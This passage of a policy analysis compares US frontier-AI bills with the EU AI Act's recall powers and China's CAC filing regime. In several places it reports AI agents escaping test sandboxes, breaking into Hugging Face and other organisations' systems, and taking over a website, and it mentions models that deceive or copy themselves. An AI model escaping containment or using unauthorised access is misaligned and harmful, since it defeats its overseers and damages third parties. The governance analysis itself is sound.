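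The leading developers also have an interest in the rules they recommend. OpenAI releases models often, and under its proposal a slow agency could never delay a release. The proposal would also replace several state laws with one federal law. Anthropic sells itself partly on safety, so compulsory evaluation would impose costs on its rivals that it already bears. Its lower threshold of 10²⁵ operations would also cover more competitors. Even so, both companies would be among the first that had to comply, and the US government blocked Anthropic's models two days after the company published its framework. These interests are a good reason to read the texts closely, but they do not make the proposals wrong.

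OpenAI's position has also moved since June. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for mandatory national rules and shared standards on when development should slow or stop. He also endorsed SB 813, AB 1405 and two other California bills, and said the recent jump in capabilities had led the company to support some bills it had not endorsed before. He did not say whether a government should be able to enforce a stop. This issue is the main difference between OpenAI and Anthropic, and a company that sincerely wants a shared standard will eventually have to say what happens to a developer that ignores it.

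### Thresholds, delays and unreliable tests

Any threshold based on computing power will catch fewer dangerous models as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency triples every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take about 3.3 × 10²⁵ next year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ the year after. It would fall outside the FRONTIER Act within months, and the bill lets the Commerce Department raise the thresholds but not lower them, presumably because the sponsors wanted to reassure small developers. Under the Risk Evaluation Act, the Energy Secretary could propose any new definition, but Congress would have to approve it. Anthropic's proposed threshold would still cover the model after two years, though not after three, and the company suggests eventually adding a threshold based on capabilities. That would be better, but somebody would have to test each model to find out whether it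 is covered. A sensible compromise would be to require a quick test above a low computing threshold and impose heavier duties only on models that do worryingly well on it.

Slow agencies are a greater problem for licensing than for disclosure. OpenAI would let a release go ahead when the evaluator is late, which protects developers but gives them an incentive to submit models when the office is busiest. The FRONTIER Act relies on private verifiers, who can hire faster and pay more than the government, but verification would still start slowly. The Commerce Department would have 180 days after enactment to write the rules and would then have to license a verifier, and very large developers would have a further year to hire one. If Congress passed the bill in early 2027, compulsory verification could hardly begin before the second half of 2028. The section on emergency orders has no such delay,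 so for the first year or two the law would work mainly as an emergency power, without most of the inspection meant to inform it.

Private verifiers have a conflict of interest because the company they judge also hires them. Anthropic calls this danger "evaluator shopping" and suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign good ones at random in important cases. The FRONTIER Act lets the developer choose, but requires the government to revoke a verifier's licence if models it verified turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had warned about the problem. The threat of losing a licence is a strong incentive to be careful, but the bill weakens the other incentive, liability, by making verifiers immune from lawsuits over catastrophes unless an injured person can prove wilful misconduct.

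The state of the science limits how well any of these designs can work. Under the FRONTIER Act, risk mitigation is acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a verifier expects a model to bring $100 billion of benefits and to have a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the model passes easily. If the chance is really 10 per cent, the expected damage equals the benefits. No existing test can reliably distinguish 1 per cent from 10 per cent for an event that has never happened, so the verifier's conclusion would depend mostly on judgement.

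Opponents of licensing take this uncertainty as a reason not to let anyone block a model yet, and it supports the Hawley–Blumenthal approach of collecting results for a few years first. The reply is that uncertainty is no more a reason to release a model than to delay it, and that some results are clear enough to act on. If several testers independently get working instructions for a pathogen from a model, a government need not calculate a probability before asking the developer to wait. A power to delay a release for a few weeks and repeat the test seems easier to defend than a full licence or no power at all.

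### Models that never leave the building

The Risk Evaluation Act's ban on deployment would not cover a model that a developer uses only internally, because the bill defines deployment as giving access to a system outside the developer's custody. The developer would still have to take part in the programme, but the bill gives the Energy Department no way to restrict that use. The evaluation OpenAI proposes would also apply only before public release, but its proposal adds periodic outside assessments that would cover highly capable internal systems.

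The FRONTIER Act handles internal use best of the four. Verifiers must examine it, developers must state in incident reports whether it was involved, and an emergency order can suspend it. If the law had been in force in July 2026, OpenAI would probably have had 72 hours to report the Hugging Face breach as a loss of control. Under Anthropic's definition, which closely follows California's, a loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury. The breach might not have qualified, even though it was the most alarming incident of the year. Broadening that definition would burden developers very little.

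Lehane instead suggests a duty to notify other organisations promptly if a model breaks through their security and reaches protected systems or data. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported in August that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted to add containment rules to the FRONTIER Act. Those rules would address the failure of the sandbox itself.

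### Whether federal law should replace state law

Congress can preempt state law, which prevents states from making or enforcing their own rules on a subject. A draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June would do this for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act's preemption section has no end date. It would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. State attorneys general could instead opt in to receive the federal reports and sue companies that break the federal rules.

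This would probably displace the core of SB 53 and the RAISE Act, though a state might argue that its existing duties are not "new". It might leave room for California's kill switch, because a simple requirement that a developer be able to stop its own models is not obviously a rule about disclosure, auditing or reporting. It would also displace any state licensing requirement, because the bill expressly covers any approval that a developer must obtain before release.

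The argument for a single national law is strong in principle. A model released in California reaches New York immediately, and making a company write the same report in several formats adds little safety. OpenAI wants Congress to build on the state laws and then preempt them, which it calls "reverse federalism". Anthropic would accept preemption only if the federal law were at least as strong as Anthropic's own framework, and only for the safety functions that the law covers. The FRONTIER Act is weaker than that framework in some respects, such as its higher computing threshold, and stronger in others, such as its 72-hour deadline.

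The FRONTIER Act's preemption section has no delayed start, but its duties on large developers begin a year or more after enactment. Read literally, the bill could suspend state reporting rules before the federal ones apply. Congress could avoid the gap by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement takes effect.

No federal law is yet in place to replace the state laws. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the House science committee advanced a bill in June to put CAISI into law. But *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the summer's AI bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. New York's law takes effect on 1 January, and any bills Congress has not passed by 3 January will lapse.

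## Standing powers in the European Union and China

The bills before Congress would create powers that the European Union and China already have. The EU lets developers release a model without permission, but it supervises them afterwards and can order the model off the European market. China requires public AI services to pass a security assessment before they launch and can suspend them later. Both can act before a system does harm, but a company that disagrees with the regulator is in a much stronger position in the EU than in China.

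### Duties on the most capable models

The EU's AI Act of 2024 treats general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, separately from the products that companies build on them. Its strictest rules for these models apply to those with "systemic risk", which could harm public health, security or society on a European scale. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a model enters this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission designates it. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold.

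The Act gives the developer of such a model four continuing duties, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces in *Article 55*. The developer must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including deliberate attacks on it; assess and mitigate systemic risks; report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay"; and protect the model and the machines that hold it against intruders.

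A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it, but Meta has not (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The code defines "without undue delay" by setting deadlines for a first report: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harm. H.R. 9917 would allow fifteen days for all of these.

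A developer must also notify the Commission when it knows it is developing a model of this class, but it does not have to wait for an answer. The Act is therefore not a licensing system, and the Commission has to justify stopping a model.

These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026. Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026). Amendments took effect six days before the enforcement powers did. They postponed the obligations for "high-risk" AI systems and banned systems that generate intimate images without consent, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives the new dates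 as December 2027 and, for high-risk systems built into regulated products, August 2028. The amendments did not change the powers to restrict or recall a general-purpose model.

### From a request to a recall

The AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, prefers informal technical talks with developers and uses formal powers when the talks are not enough, according to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

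The mildest of these powers is a request for information. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, the Commission must state the request's legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and warn the company about fines for misleading answers. The AI Office can evaluate the model itself if the answers are insufficient or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. The European Commission's *Article 92* requires the Office to consult the Board, which represents the member states, first. The Commission may bring in independent experts and demand access to the model. The procedural rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since August 2026, allow it to ask for the weights, the source code, the hosting infrastructure and every level of access that the company's own staff have.

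The European Commission's *Article 93* lists three kinds of measures that the Commission can then request. It can ask a developer to comply with the rules on documentation, copyright and legal representation for general-purpose models. It can ask for mitigation measures if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. It can also ask the developer to restrict the availability of a model, withdraw it or recall it. The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems, and the same meanings presumably apply to models. Withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall also takes the product out of service for existing customers.

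The Commission needs an evaluation before it can ask for a new safeguard, but the text sets no such condition for a recall, which only has to be "necessary and appropriate". On this reading, in the dispute over Claude Fable 5, a European official would have needed weeks of testing before asking Anthropic to send coding requests to an older model, but could have asked for the whole model's withdrawal at once. EU law also requires measures to be proportionate, so a court would expect the Commission to have considered something milder. The Commission could perhaps avoid the evaluation requirement by calling the rerouting of coding requests a restriction on availability. Companies can also offer commitments during talks, and the Commission may make these binding.

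Ignoring one of these measures can lead to a fine, although the Act calls them requests. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum at 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to breaking the Act's rules, misleading the Commission and refusing it access to a model.

Suppose a company has a turnover of €50 billion, a quarter of it from the EU. It earns about €34 million a day there, and the largest fine would be €1.5 billion, or roughly 44 days of European sales. If the company defied a recall for longer than that, it would take in more than it paid in fines, unless the Commission fined it again. The European fine would still deter the company more than H.R. 9917's daily penalty would deter one of the same size, mainly because a European recall threatens only a quarter of its sales.

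### What the company can do about it

Before fining a company, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to submit a reply of up to 50 pages. The March 2026 draft of the procedural rules had allowed 14 days. The company can see the documents cited in the findings, and outside lawyers and experts can usually see the rest of the file under strict confidentiality. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

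Different rules apply to a recall. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* shows that the AI Act takes them from the EU's general law on product inspections. Under that law, an authority must state the exact grounds for a measure and normally give the company at least ten working days to comment first. If the matter is too urgent to wait, it can act immediately, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission follows a similar sequence when it shuts down a reactor.

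Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* confirms that EU judges can review every decision the Commission takes under the Act. Challenging a measure in court does not suspend it, but a company can ask the court to suspend it while the case continues.

The AI Act does not say how long these steps should take. The ten working days are the only fixed wait before a recall. The other times in the table are hypothetical, for a case that goes through every step without urgency.

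| Step | Legal minimum | Assumed time |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information and reply | None | 4 weeks |
| Consulting the Board and arranging access | None | 3 weeks |
| Testing the model | None | 6 weeks |
| Hearing the company | 10 working days | 2 weeks |
| Drafting and adopting the decision | None | 3 weeks |
| Total | | 18 weeks |

Eighteen weeks is quick compared with the two and a half years the FDA took with Makena, but the US government stopped Fable three days after it went on sale.

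Only the procedural rules give the Commission a faster power. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, it can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market. It needs only a prima facie finding, meaning that the evidence at first sight points to a breach of the Act by the developer. The Commission could not use this power against a dangerous model whose developer had followed every rule, but the duty to mitigate systemic risks is so broad that it could usually allege some breach.

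A company would have good arguments against such an order. The AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models never mentions interim measures, so the Commission has arguably given itself a power that only the EU's legislature could grant. The Act lists ignoring a measure requested under Article 93 as an offence, but not ignoring an interim one. The order also has no fixed end date. The Commission would probably reply that the Act already lets it restrict a model and that the procedural rules only explain how to do so quickly. It could avoid the argument by using Article 93 directly and hearing the company afterwards.

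### The first four months

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reports that more than 30 companies received one, most of which had not yet been talking to the AI Office informally. On 11 September, in answer to a question about OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said publicly that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models "in extreme cases".

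By then several incidents had come to light. In May, thousands of these agents had taken over a German-language website, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). OpenAI filed an incident report on this, but Regnier would not say when it had arrived. The Commission confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI filed no formal report about another attack in May, on the software package distribution service RubyGems (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). Euractiv adds that the law is unclear about how serious an incident has to be before a developer must report it, which weakens the reporting duty that the AI Office depends on most.

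It emerged in October that OpenAI and Anthropic had also received formal requests. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient. The cases concern the Hugging Face breach and an Anthropic model that gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said the first requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

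Some lawyers doubt that the AI Act applies to these incidents, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the inquiry as a test of that question. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and the agents escaped from tests. However, Article 55 expressly includes risks that stem from a model's development, and one of the two models that broke into Hugging Face was already on sale. The Commission's case looks reasonably strong for that model and weak for one that a company never intends to release. If the lawyers are right, the EU has little authority over internal use, where some of the worst incidents of 2026 began.

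On 8 December AI Founders' *Brusel jde po OpenAI a Anthropicu* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission was preparing its first formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic over what they had reported and how they controlled their agents. By then the Commission had not publicly announced any compulsory evaluation, request for measures or fine. It had, however, obtained some access without compulsion. According to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, Anthropic turned down a meeting in the spring with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency about its Mythos model, citing short notice. Regnier replied that the Commission would secure access once its powers began, if it needed to. By 10 September the agency was testing both Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

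### China's filing system

In July 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services. Article 17 requires any service that can influence public opinion or mobilise people to undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm with the regulator. Officials apply this to almost any public chatbot. In practice, the developer submits its test results to the provincial office of the CAC, which runs its own tests and passes the application to Beijing, and the service cannot open until the regulator accepts the filing. This often takes months. By the end of March 2025 the CAC had accepted 346 services.

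A technical standard from February 2024 describes the assessment, and a similar national standard followed in 2025. The developer tests the model for 31 risks, including subversion of state power, discrimination, breaches of commercial secrecy and violations of privacy. It draws at least 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5 per cent of harmless ones.

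A model can therefore give 100 bad answers to 1,000 questions and still pass. That failure rate may be tolerable for insults, but not for instructions to make a pathogen. Loss of control is not one of the 31 risks, although the 2024 standard advises developers to pay attention to long-term dangers, such as models that deceive people or copy themselves.

After a service opens, officials can inspect it and require the developer to explain its training data and algorithms. A developer that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, retrain the model and report the matter. If a developer breaks the rules and no other law specifies a penalty, officials can issue a warning and order a correction under Article 21. If the developer refuses, or the circumstances are serious, officials can order it to suspend the service. If the service comes from abroad, Article 20 requires the CAC to have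 other bodies take "technical measures", which usually means blocking the service.

Chinese officials use such powers far more often than the Commission does. In the first stage of a 2025 campaign against the misuse of AI, the CAC reported taking action against more than 3,500 AI products, including apps and agents. Most were probably small, and the figure does not show how many were dangerous, so it is better evidence that the regulator is ready to act than that it acts against the right products.

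The Interim Measures don't apply to companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A laboratory can therefore run a powerful model internally, or publish its weights for foreigners to download, without filing the model. The EU's disputed research exemption may allow similar internal use.

### Emergency powers and the concern about loss of control

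China's national emergency response plan, which the Communist Party and the government revised in February 2025, includes AI among the dangers officials should prepare for. Two months later, Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China needed systems for monitoring AI, warning of risks and responding to emergencies. The emergency plan assigns responsibilities in general terms and has no separate procedure for stopping a model.

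Chinese officials would hardly need a shutdown power specific to AI. The Emergency Response Law lets local governments restrict the use of equipment and close premises, which could include data centres, during an emergency. With the State Council's approval, the authorities can also use the Cybersecurity Law to restrict communications in a whole region to protect national security or public order. Before that law existed, the government cut off most of Xinjiang's internet after riots in July 2009 and did not fully restore it for about ten months. Since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents within an hour, and most other network operators within four. Those deadlines are much shorter than any in the European code, but they cover network incidents, not everything an AI model might do.

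Chinese institutions have started to treat loss of control as a separate problem. The news site ifeng reported that on 3 November 2026 China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. Standards that applied from training onward could close the gap for internal models, but the announcement was only a statement of intent. The same month, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The essay does not bind officials, but ministries read *Qiushi* to learn the leadership's priorities, so it makes strict rules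 on loss of control more likely.

### A dangerous model on a Friday evening

Suppose people in Europe and China can use a model that an American company hosts in the United States. On a Friday evening, a university laboratory tells regulators in both places that a simple prompt makes the model give working instructions for producing a pathogen. The company disputes this and keeps the model running.

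The AI Office can phone the company and send a formal request for information that night. But under the procedural rules, every time limit starts on the next working day, so if the Commission gave the company 24 hours to answer, the company would have until the end of Monday.

By Sunday, the Commission could still lawfully order the company to stop offering the model in the EU as an interim measure, if officials had enough evidence of a breach to satisfy a court later. The Commission can take decisions in writing without a meeting, and the rules do not make it wait before issuing an urgent order. Compliance would then be up to the company, because the AI Act gives the Commission no way to shut down the model directly, and a fine would take at least another three weeks. Most large companies would probably comply and block European users. The order would not stop Americans from getting the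 same instructions.

Italy's data protection authority has shown that a European regulator can use privacy law to stop a chatbot over a weekend. On Friday 31 March 2023, it announced that OpenAI had to stop processing Italians' data immediately, citing a data breach, the lack of a legal basis for training on personal data and missing age checks. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy within about a day and restored it four weeks later, after making changes. The order covered only Italy and did not concern catastrophic risk. A privacy regulator would have trouble justifying a similar order over pathogen risk, just as export law was poorly suited to dealing with a jailbreak.

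If the company had never completed a filing, its public service in China would be unlawful, and the CAC could have the website blocked and the app removed from stores on Friday night without showing that the model was dangerous. It could also tell Chinese companies that had built the model into their own products to switch it off. In many cases there would be little left to do, since China already blocks ChatGPT and the leading American developers do not offer their models there. People using a VPN might still reach the model.

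The CAC can act quickly, as it did against Didi, a ride-hailing company. Didi sold shares in New York on Wednesday 30 June 2021. On Friday the CAC announced a security review and stopped the company from registering new users. On Sunday, in a notice of a few lines, it accused Didi of seriously violating the rules on personal data and ordered app stores to remove the app. A year later it published a fuller explanation and fined Didi more than 8 billion yuan. The app returned in January 2023.

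| Question | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Necessity; for an urgent order, an apparent breach and a risk of serious damage | A missing assessment, illegal content or another violation |
| Decider | European Commission | CAC, its local offices and other agencies |
| Evidence | Documents, incident reports and tests of the model | Assessments, inspections and monitoring of content |
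| Speed | Possibly a weekend; about four months by the ordinary route | Hours or days |
| Reach | The EU market | Public services in mainland China |
| Review | EU courts | The agency or its superior, then Chinese courts |
| End | No fixed date; prompt review if the company was not heard first | When officials accept the correction |

### The case against Brussels

The most common complaint about the EU is that it acts too slowly. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach on 21 July, and twelve weeks passed before the public learned that the company had received a formal request for information about it. The Commission can reply that it had no enforcement powers for the first twelve days, that it was talking to the company throughout, and that companies will tell it more if they expect further talks than if they expect a fine. But the talks had evidently not produced the documents it wanted.

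A shortage of staff makes the delay worse. Soares reported in July that the AI Office had 145 employees, including 38 working on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The safety team had about one person for each company that received a request in August. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation to have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030, and the Commission has asked for 38 more employees in the 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a research organisation, wants the office to concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models. That seems sensible, since staff who are writing to small companies have less time for frontier models.

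Developers object that the rules are burdensome. A Dutch business association complained that "all levels of access granted to employees" was an inconsistent standard, since companies give their staff different access. It also objected that a company could not contest the terms before complying. The final rules kept the phrase but require access to be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation. They also let the Commission make a company switch off logs that would record the Commission's tests. This is reasonable, because a developer that knew the tests could prepare its model for them. But a developer that cannot see who is handling its weights may not notice a theft. Sealed logs that a third party opens only after a suspected theft might satisfy both sides.

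The US government's possible reaction also gives the Commission reason to hesitate, since nearly all the models it might recall are American. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies. Europeans' anger at losing access in June could make the Commission more or less willing to order a recall, because it would take away the same tools.

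### The case against Beijing

Critics of the Chinese system say that no independent body checks how officials use it. Companies can ask for administrative review of an order and then sue, but the order normally stays in force during the process. No large technology company appears to have publicly sued the CAC over an order like Didi's. Jamie Horsley argued in *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022) that the CAC escapes many legal constraints on ordinary agencies because it is also an office of the Communist Party. The rules also give officials wide discretion, since almost any failure can count as "serious circumstances".

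Defenders answer that technology changes too fast for detailed rules, and that a regulator that tested a service before it opened can judge an emergency better than a court. The second point is fair, and the American record with Fable supports it. But while knowing the product justifies letting officials act first, it doesn't excuse them from explaining their decisions later. If they never have to publish their evidence, other developers can't learn what went wrong or tell a safety measure from a political one.

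China's assessment mixes political obedience with safety. The first group of risks in the standard concerns "core socialist values", and a model that discusses the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings too freely could be kept off the market even if it were safe. Censorship has given Chinese developers and regulators practical experience in controlling what a model produces, and some of it applies to safety because a filter for forbidden politics works much like a filter for weapons instructions. But that experience is limited to a model's answers to users, and an agent that copies its own weights or breaks into another company's servers could still pass every question in the test's question bank.
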